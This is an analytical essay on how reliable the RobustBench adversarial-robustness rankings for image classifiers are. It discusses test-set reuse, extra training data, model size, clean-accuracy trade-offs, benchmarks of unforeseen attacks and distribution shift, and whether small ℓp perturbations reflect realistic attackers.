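All ImageNet entries use the same threshold, but their image sizes differ. Croce and colleagues argue that the threshold needs no adjustment for the number of values in an image, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately. But an attacker can change about three times as many values in a 384 by 384 pixel image as in a 224 by 224 one, while the network also receives more detail from the larger image, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

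Designers with little computing power often shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) runs a reduced version of AutoAttack on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. It reports scores about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's and attributes the excess to the weaker attacks. But the excess is zero for the model at rank 9 and 0.6 points for the one at rank 5. A random quarter of the test set can easily be half a point easier or harder than the whole, so some of the excess may be due to the choice of images.

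The paper's own comparisons are safer, because it reruns the original models under the same shortened test. Its largest network gains 2.3 points from the proposed defence, or about 57 of the 2,500 images. That is too many to plausibly be due to chance in which images were used, but the defence also obscures gradients, so the attacks may have missed more adversarial examples on the defended model. The smallest gain, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, amounts to ten images and could easily be chance.

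### Choosing settings on the test set

Researchers have used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for well over a decade. When a designer compares several versions of a model on those images and keeps the best, the winning score includes some luck. If the scores of ten training runs have a standard deviation of 0.22 points, the best will on average be 0.34 points above the mean. Part of that gain comes from better weights, and part from a good fit to these particular images.

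Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, give an unusually open example. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other, whereas WideResNets, which dominate the CIFAR tables, apply small filters across the image. Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer with five different weights on the robustness term of the TRADES loss, then measured each version on the test set:

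| Weight on the robustness term | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

They kept the weight of 3 and reported that the network beat the best WideResNet they knew of, which had 71.07%. It did so in only two of the five settings. Their larger transformer reached 74.97%, which is far enough above 71.07% to avoid this problem. That score would also beat the current leader, but the model is not in the April 2026 table, so the figure comes only from the designers' own test.

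Researchers can avoid such choices by holding back some training images for comparing versions. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and picked each method's final weights by accuracy on those images.

Some evidence suggests that reuse hasn't made the main ranking meaningless. Croce and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection built to resemble CIFAR-10, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the old images generally had higher robust accuracy on the new ones. But those models range from zero to over 60% robust accuracy, so the correlation is weak evidence about the order of two entries half a point apart. The correlation would also be the same if reuse had inflated every model's score equally.

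### Extra training images

CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 training images. The first 37 entries in the main table all use more images than that, either directly or through the model they build on. The extra-data column marks only 26 of the 98 defended models, but another 22 used synthetic images.

The effect is easiest to see with the network held constant. Several groups have trained a WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. RobustBench lists these results:

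| Designers | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | real photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
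| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows are for the same network and come from the same paper. Extra photographs raised its robust accuracy by 8.7 points and moved it from rank 47 to rank 13. In Rebuffi and colleagues' paper, real photographs added 2.4 points more than a million synthetic images did.

Wang and colleagues used half as many synthetic images as Gowal and colleagues had in 2021, yet scored 4.6 points higher. They attribute the gain to better diffusion models. Readers can't confirm this from the table alone, because the two groups' training also differed in other ways.

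In a cleaner experiment, Wu and colleagues varied only the proportion of synthetic training images, drawn from a pool of 50 million, and kept the transformer, training method and number of epochs the same. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with no synthetic images, 62.6% with a tenth of the mix synthetic, and 73.8% with nine-tenths. These figures would be lower under AutoAttack, but the difference of almost 17 points is larger than the gap between rank 1 and rank 47.

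Transformers probably benefit more than most networks from synthetic images, since they tend to overfit small datasets. Wu and colleagues' transformer did best when 90% of the training images were synthetic, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that 80% worked best for WideResNets.

Pan and Yao also warn, citing a 2025 study by Pan and others, that some of the hundreds of millions of synthetic images may closely resemble test images. This could make a model look more robust than it would be on unfamiliar photographs. If the generator learned only from the training images, the resemblance is not cheating, and a model trained on pictures of more kinds of frog may really be better at recognising frogs. But the resemblance still gives these models an advantage unrelated to the defence.

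### Network size and training length

Rebuffi and colleagues trained four networks with a million synthetic images each, and RobustBench lists them all:

| Network, from smallest to largest | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.58% |

Going from the smallest network to the largest adds 7.9 points, but the last step adds only 0.4. Size also helps less when training images are scarce. With extra photographs, Gowal and colleagues gained 3.1 points in 2020 by replacing a WideResNet-28-10 with a WideResNet-70-16. Without the extra photographs, they gained only 0.3 points by replacing a WideResNet-34-20 with the same large network, although that was a smaller increase in size.

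Wang and colleagues' two entries differ by 3.4 points, but this gap can't be credited to network size alone, because the larger network was also trained on 50 million synthetic images instead of 20 million. Bartoldson and colleagues' entries at ranks 1 and 3 both used 300 million, so they give a cleaner comparison. The larger network is 2.1 points ahead.

Longer training helps too. Wu and colleagues report these scores for their transformers under AutoAttack:

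| Transformer | 2,000 epochs | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 71.31% | 72.52% (6,000 epochs) |
| Larger | 72.17% | 74.97% (10,000 epochs) |

Training the larger network five times as long added 2.8 points, more than three times the gain from switching to it from the smaller network. Based on the reported training speeds, the longest run would take about 16 times as long as the shortest on the same hardware. A group without that hardware could have a better training method and still rank lower.

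### How much is left for the method?

Two pairs near the top of the table come close to isolating the method. Each pair has the same or nearly the same network size and the same number of synthetic images:

| What changed from Wang and colleagues' model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Network design (*Robust Principles*, rank 4) | 70.69% | 71.07% |
| Training loss (*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, rank 9) | 67.31% | 67.73% |

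The gains are 38 and 42 images. They would be distinguishable from chance only if the models in each pair disagreed on fewer than about 4% to 5% of the test set, and even then a second training run might give a different result. Wu and colleagues took the WideResNet behind the lower score in the second row, retrained it with a different optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), and got 67.42%. So changing the optimiser, which is not a defence, could produce about a quarter of the gain from the new loss.

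Methods made a much bigger difference in earlier years. The main table has 20 entries that use a WideResNet-34-10 with no added images. Among these, Mądry and colleagues' model scores 44.04%, and the best, from Addepalli and colleagues' 2022 paper on large perturbations, scores 58.04%. This 14-point gain is almost half the gap between Mądry and colleagues' model and the current leader. A larger network or more data can't explain the gain, but some of it may come from longer training or better settings.

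Addepalli and colleagues' model ranks 39th overall, so readers looking for the best method for a fixed network and dataset would miss it if they checked only the top entries. Croce and colleagues ask readers to take such differences between entries into account and flag some of them in notes below the titles. They also mention entries with goals beyond robust accuracy, such as a compressed network or fast training. These models can meet those goals and still rank low.

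### Twenty-one methods under the same conditions

Pan and Yao's benchmark, published in April 2026, removes these differences. It covers fast adversarial training, which replaces the many attack steps of ordinary PGD training with one or a few. This method risks catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness suddenly drops to near zero during training while clean accuracy stays high.

They reimplemented 21 methods, including ordinary PGD training for comparison. On CIFAR-10, they used each method to train a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, batch size and image augmentation, and no added data.

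The top eight methods scored within 1.4 points of each other. PGD training with weight averaging, which smooths the network's weights during training, came first with 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two fast methods, NuAT and LIET, scored 50.10% and 49.99% and took less than half as long to train.

Without weight averaging, PGD training scored 44.33%, about six points less than with it. That difference is larger than the advantage many papers claim for a new defence, so a paper that adds weight averaging to its own method but not to the baseline could report a large gain even if the new defence adds no robustness.

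Pan and Yao don't compare their results with the originally published ones. But four of their methods also have entries on RobustBench, where the networks differ:

| Method | Network on RobustBench | RobustBench | Same network for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% | 50.49% (44.33% without weight averaging) |
| GradAlign | PreActResNet-18 | 43.93% | 47.99% |
| FGSM with a random start | PreActResNet-18 | 43.21% | 43.09% |
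| Free adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 41.47% | 44.34% |

GradAlign is almost level with PGD training on the leaderboard. On equal terms, it is 2.5 points behind PGD training with weight averaging and 3.7 points ahead of PGD training without it. The last two methods in the ranking swap places, but this change is doubtful because the random-start method had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across its three runs. ELLE averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. A leaderboard that accepts a single set of weights would show only how well such a method can do when training succeeds.

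The choice of attack also changed the ranking. Under a 50-step PGD attack, LIET came first and PGD training with weight averaging came eighth, but under AutoAttack, PGD training with weight averaging came first. SSAT's accuracy fell from 51.46% under PGD to 38.33% under AutoAttack. A designer who tested a defence only with PGD could therefore claim in good faith that it beat ordinary adversarial training.

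Using the same settings for every method isn't necessarily fair, since settings that suit one may hold another back. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer needed a different optimiser from the one WideResNets use. With the usual optimiser, its clean accuracy was 75.06% instead of 94.35%, and they reported no robust accuracy. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, NuAT came second on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100, which could be due to the method or the shared settings. Pan and Yao also helped to devise four of the methods, which finished third, fifth, sixth and seventh on CIFAR-10. They have published their code, so others can check whether different settings would change the ranking.

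The benchmark is narrower in scope than a leaderboard. It shows which method does best with a small network and 50,000 images, but a different method may do best with a huge network and 300 million images.

### The clean accuracy that defended models give up

Even if a higher robust accuracy comes entirely from the defence, it may cost accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel measured this for all 186 defended models in four RobustBench tables. He took the best and median undefended models from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, and also looked for an undefended model with the same architecture as each defended one. These are the average losses in clean accuracy:

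| Dataset and norm | Against the best undefended model | Against the median undefended model | Against the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.0 points | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best model matters to someone choosing what to deploy, but it overstates the accuracy lost to the defence because the best model may have a better architecture or more training data. The last column gives a closer estimate. It is still rough because Bunzel had no undefended result for the exact architecture of about half the models and used a related architecture instead. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 points to 14.0, but only ten models remain.

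The reference figures are uncertain too. Bunzel uses an accuracy of 96.0% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench's own model of that type has 94.78%. Many defended models were also trained on millions of synthetic images, while the undefended ones were not. With the same images, the undefended models might have been more accurate, so the last column could understate how much the defence reduces accuracy.

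The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ are on average 5.9 points below the best undefended model in clean accuracy, about half the average loss for the whole table. Extra training data probably explains much of why they lose less, since it raises clean and robust accuracy together. The smallest loss in the table, 4.3 points, comes from a model that combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

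How much these losses matter depends on how often attacks happen. If a share a of all images comes from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × robust accuracy

The fifth entry in the main table is 0.98 points ahead of the sixth under attack but 1.94 points behind it on clean images. By this formula, the fifth is better only if more than about 66% of all images are attacks. It ranks above the sixth because the ranking covers only the case in which every image is an attack.

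The same calculation shows how common attacks must be before a defended model makes fewer errors than the best undefended one, assuming the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, and the leading defended model does better once more than about 7% of images are attacked. On CIFAR-100, the best undefended model has a clean accuracy of 96.08%. The leading defended model has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and an accuracy of 42.67% under AutoAttack, so it does better once more than about 33% of images are attacked. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, the defended model would be worth using at a lower attack rate.

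## Does a high rank carry over to other perturbations, other images and real attackers?

Weighing clean accuracy against robust accuracy by the share of attacked images assumes that every attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. Attackers can also warp or recolour an image, and a deployed classifier receives photographs from sources other than those of the test set. Adversarial training usually helps in these cases too, but the models that rank highest under ℓ∞ often do not perform best in them.

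### Nine kinds of attack

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, using RobustBench's three admission rules. Three of the attacks make ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. Two others, StAdv and the elastic attack, move pixels slightly, and ReColor changes colours smoothly across the image. Two more alter the frequencies that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels. The ninth limits a distance called LPIPS, which compares two images by a trained network's internal outputs and matches human perception better than an ℓp norm does.

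Some of these attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a small network, a ResNet-18, trained against that very attack. They call the result the competitiveness ratio. Here is an invented example with three attacks:

| | ℓ∞ | Colour change | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 60% | 48% | 2% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on that attack | 75% | 60% | 40% |
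| Competitiveness ratio | 80 | 80 | 5 |

The model's average ratio is 55, but its worst is 5. Dai and colleagues rank models by each of these figures separately.

A model that Madaan and colleagues trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, with extra data, had the highest average, 67.8. Dai and colleagues tested two networks of the same size trained with Rebuffi and colleagues' method, which led RobustBench at the time. The one trained on ℓ2 changes came second with 65.4. The one trained on ℓ∞ changes came seventh, although it had the best result of all 16 models against elastic attacks, a ratio of 38.5.

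The best model in the worst-case ranking scored only 3.3. This ratio means that its accuracy under some attack was at most 3.3%, well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The top three models in this ranking were fourth to sixth by average and had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16, at about 72%. Their worst-case scores, from 2.5 to 3.3, are too close to show that one is meaningfully safer than another.

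Some of the 180 attacks are also very strong. The ℓ∞ perturbations go up to 0.1 (about 25/255), which is large enough that they can reliably fool people. Dividing by the accuracy of a specially trained network only partly corrects for this, because that network may have learned to keep the original label where people would change it.

### Larger networks and more data

Larger networks, more training images and longer training all raise scores on RobustBench. Dai and colleagues trained their own ResNets to find out whether these changes also help against many kinds of attack. They used weaker ℓp attacks in these tests to save time, so the scores can be compared with each other but not with the leaderboard's.

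Networks with 18 and 34 layers generally had higher competitiveness ratios than those with 50 and 101 layers, whether they were trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 or LPIPS changes. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the kind of attack used in training. But these networks were trained only on the original images, and larger networks might do better with the hundreds of millions of synthetic images used to train the current RobustBench leader.

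Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio for every kind of training. It made little difference to the worst case after ℓ∞ or LPIPS training but lowered it after ℓ2 training. With LPIPS training, the extra images also clearly reduced the worst ratio against StAdv and ReColor. Longer training generally raised the average but lowered the worst case. Both changes can therefore make a model more robust on average but weaker against a particular attack.

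### Attacks that the designer did not foresee

A defence can do well against a list of attacks because its designer trained it on them. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) therefore proposed keeping some attacks for testing only. Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 models against eight attacks on 100 of ImageNet's classes. Four of the attacks were new, including one that adjusts the brightness and direction of artificial snowflakes until the classifier fails.

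The score resembles the competitiveness ratio. For each attack, it divides the sum of a model's accuracies at six strengths by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieves. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and a noise pattern called Gabor.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average for six other attacks |
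|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | **89.1** | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | **50.7** |

Adversarial training at 4/255 tripled the average against the other attacks, so the robustness carries over to some extent. But training at 16/255 raised the ℓ∞ score by another 17 points and lowered the average against the other attacks by almost five. Of the five defended models in the table, the ℓ2 model has the second-lowest ℓ∞ score but the highest average against the other attacks.

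A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), keeps the title but uses all of ImageNet and a larger set of 19 attacks. The score is the model's average accuracy under eight of these attacks at medium strength. The researchers ran a study with people to check that images altered at this strength still show the same thing. Four of the eight attacks are elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor. The other four use wood-grain rings, horizontal bars with shifted colours, uneven pixelation, and a "kaleidoscope" of coloured polygons laid over the picture.

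| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large transformer | 86.1% | 15.3% | **27.7%** | **14.2%** |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.1% | **58.0%** | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | **87.3%** | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
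| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The three ResNet-50 rows differ only in how the model was trained. Training on ℓ∞ changes raised the average from 1.6% to 10.0%, and training on ℓ2 changes instead raised it to 13.9%. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline.

DINOv2 has the highest average without any adversarial training, although PGD reduces its accuracy to 15.3%. It is a large network pre-trained on a huge collection of photographs, so comparing it with the ℓ∞ models is not a fair test of training methods. Its lead also depends on the kaleidoscope attack, under which DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy and the ViT-base model keeps 8.1%. Without that attack, ViT-base would rank above DINOv2, with an average of 28.3% compared with 25.1%.

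The choice of attacks affects the ranking, as it does with DEEPSEC's averages. Dai and colleagues let visitors to their website select attacks and see the resulting scores, but the official ranking always uses all nine. Scionis and colleagues' 2026 comparison avoids much of this choice by testing only four norms, but it includes no warping or recolouring. The ranks also changed a great deal under those norms.

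### Photographs from other sources

A classifier in use also receives images that no attacker has altered but that differ from its training photographs. RobustBench has separate tables for common corruptions of this kind, such as noise, blur and fog. The score is the average accuracy over all types and severities of corruption, so a model can rank highly even if it nearly always fails on one type at one severity.

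Croce and colleagues also used their collection of downloadable models to test whether adversarially robust models are more accurate on other images. They tried corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the newly collected photographs of CIFAR-10.1, and CINIC-10, which has the same classes but images from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on all three when no attack was applied. On the corrupted pictures, defended models often did significantly better than undefended ones, especially those trained on ℓ2 perturbations.

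Clean accuracy may explain part of this correlation. Croce and colleagues note that higher robust accuracy often comes with higher clean accuracy, and a model that recognises more ordinary photographs will probably also recognise more photographs from other sources. Isolating the effect of robustness would require comparing models with equal clean accuracy.

Under AutoAttack, the correlation found on CIFAR-10.1 between robust accuracy on the original images and on the new ones also held for the other changed images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale in *OODRobustBench*, with 706 models and about 60,700 evaluations under attack. They used 23 changes to the images and six kinds of attack not used in training. Robustness on the original data predicted robustness on the changed data so well that they call the linear trend "almost perfect".

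The 2023 preprint of *OODRobustBench* reports that robustness fell on changed images by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, 31% for CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2 and 24% for ImageNet models. A model's published score therefore probably overstates its robustness on photographs from a new source, even if its rank is about right.

An almost perfect trend doesn't protect the order of close neighbours. Suppose that every model keeps 80% of its robust accuracy on new images, plus or minus a random deviation with a standard deviation of one point. If the original scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the correlation between old and new scores is above 0.99. This is how often two models would keep their order:

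| Gap on the original images | Expected gap on the new images | Chance that the order stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 points | 0.5 points | 63% |
| 2 points | 1.6 points | 87% |
| 5 points | 4 points | 99.8% |

The gap in the first row is the same as the gap between the top two entries in RobustBench's main table, so the order of those two entries on new images would be far from certain.

Ideally, a classifier would have low confidence on images that belong to none of its classes. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images of house numbers and textures and on images from CIFAR-100. Models trained for ℓ∞ robustness were generally worse than an undefended model at distinguishing these images from CIFAR-10 images using their confidence scores, while ℓ2 models were about as good as undefended ones.

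The ℓ∞ models' confidence also differed from their accuracy on ordinary test images by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for the undefended model. Most of the defended models were underconfident. Rescaling the logits after training removes much of this error. An application that relies on confidence, for example to send images with low confidence to a person, would need this correction whatever the model's rank.

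### Uneven results across classes

Averages over a whole test set also hide differences between classes. Croce and colleagues broke down the accuracy of their ℓ∞ models by class and found that robustness varied widely. Classes that were easy without an attack were mostly also the more robust ones. Deer were an exception, as accuracy on deer fell sharply under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks. Croce and colleagues suspect that models recognise deer by features that are particularly sensitive to ℓ∞ changes.

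They measure such differences by the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of robust accuracy over the classes divided by its average. Two invented models with five classes show how much it can vary at the same overall score:

| Model | Robust accuracy by class | Average | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50%, 55%, 57%, 60%, 63% | 57% | 8% |
| Y | 25%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 75% | 57% | 31% |

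X and Y would have the same rank on RobustBench, but an attacker trying to hide an object of Y's weakest class would succeed three times in four. Among the real models, a training method called MART produced noticeably larger differences between classes than other methods with a similar robust accuracy of around 57%.

Models with higher robust accuracy generally had a lower relative standard deviation, and Croce and colleagues conclude that improving robustness reduces the disparity between classes. However, some of the drop comes from dividing by a higher average. If the standard deviation stays at 10 points while the average rises from 40% to 60%, the relative figure falls from 25% to 17%, although the weakest class can still be as far behind as before. The accuracy for a single class is more useful to someone who depends on that class.

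### Are real attackers limited to small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the usual threat model doesn't describe any realistic attacker. Research on defences hands the attacker a random image and allows only a small ℓp change to it. Gilmer and colleagues went through systems that people have reasons to attack and asked what each attacker could actually do:

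| Attacker's aim | What the input must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Stream a boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers can still enjoy the match |
| Enter a building despite a face-recognition blacklist | The face does not arouse the guards' suspicion |
| Send spam as an image | The advertisement is readable |
| Unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition | Nothing |

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker needed an altered image that nobody could distinguish from the original. Such an image might be useful, for instance to delay detection, but an attacker who couldn't produce one would make a larger change. People who stream matches illegally already crop the picture or film it from a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

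They also examined the examples that other researchers had used to justify studying small changes. The most common is a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. A car must already cope with missing signs, because signs fall over in the wind. Drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras can use a spray that makes the number plate unreadable in a photograph, and the spray works even if a person checks the picture.

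Even an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed would not need to keep the ℓp distance small. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is hardly visible, but for most images it produces a large distance in every ℓp norm, because pixel values along sharp edges change a lot.

To show how little a high score guarantees, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ threshold. They changed only background pixels more than two steps from the digit's bright strokes. People could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. In another attack, which requires no knowledge of the model, they drew a random line across the digit and tried again if the model still classified it correctly. Six or fewer attempts were enough for half of the digits.

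In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this attack easier. The leading model on CIFAR-100 misclassifies 24.78% of unaltered test images, so an attacker who picked them at random would need about four on average. The best undefended model misclassifies 3.92%, so the attacker would need about 26.

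Goodfellow, one of the paper's coauthors, disagrees with this part of the argument. He points out that a test set doesn't reflect the conditions of use, and that for security the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The one-step gradient attack finds an error near almost any image that an undefended model receives. His objection is convincing for attackers who need to get a particular image past the classifier. Someone who wants to post a compromising photograph of a certain person, for example, gains nothing by submitting other pictures until one is misclassified. For an attacker who can use any image, clean accuracy matters more than Goodfellow suggests.

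### Reasons to rank by small changes anyway

Croce and colleagues accept part of the criticism, calling robustness to small ℓp changes "necessary but not sufficient". A model that should withstand every change that leaves an image's content intact must also withstand small ℓp changes, because an attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones. DINOv2 has a high average against eight other attacks, but an attacker could still fool it on most images by switching to an ℓ∞ attack.

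Whether a system needs this kind of robustness depends on how much control the attacker has. Someone who uploads a file can set every pixel value exactly, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't, because the camera, distance and light also affect the values that reach the classifier. Kang and colleagues mention online advertisers who alter pixels in their advertisements to get past ad blockers. These advertisers control the pixel values, but they could also redesign the advertisement, because viewers only need to understand it.

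Small thresholds are also worth keeping because they make robustness measurable. A program can check whether a change is within 8/255 but cannot reliably decide whether a picture still looks unsuspicious. Gilmer and colleagues doubted the measurements themselves, because later attacks had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than claimed. This objection is now weaker for most models on RobustBench, because newer attacks such as MALT have barely lowered their scores.

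Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing defences on kinds of changes that designers had not used in training, and the tests against unforeseen attacks follow this idea. These tests are closer to what an attacker might do, but their results depend on which attacks are chosen, as the kaleidoscope example shows. An ℓ∞ score is easier to reproduce and refute, though it covers fewer of the attacks that a real system might face.

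Croce and colleagues also list benefits unrelated to attackers. Robust models can be better starting points for learning new tasks, their decisions can be easier to interpret, and adversarial training can help a model generalise. Gilmer and colleagues don't object to such research, but suggest presenting it as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. These benefits don't justify preferring the model with the highest score, however. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the setting with the best ℓ∞ score was not the best against other attacks, and it had lower clean accuracy. A designer who wants a robust model for another purpose should test several for that purpose.

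According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small threshold as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. In 2018 the best defences did not seem to generalise in this way. The later tests are somewhat more encouraging, since ℓ∞ training does help against unforeseen attacks, but the ResNet-50's average of 10.0% is still far too low to rely on.

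### Deployment and regulation

Croce and colleagues state that a good RobustBench result does not guarantee that a model is safe in real use, because ℓp changes and common corruptions may not represent all realistic threats. They suggest further leaderboards for threats such as adversarial patches, combinations of norms, corruptions optimised by an attacker, and perturbations absent from a model's training.

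Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, but it specifies no norm, threshold or minimum robust accuracy. A provider could offer a RobustBench score as evidence, but would still have to explain why small ℓp changes are a relevant threat to its system.
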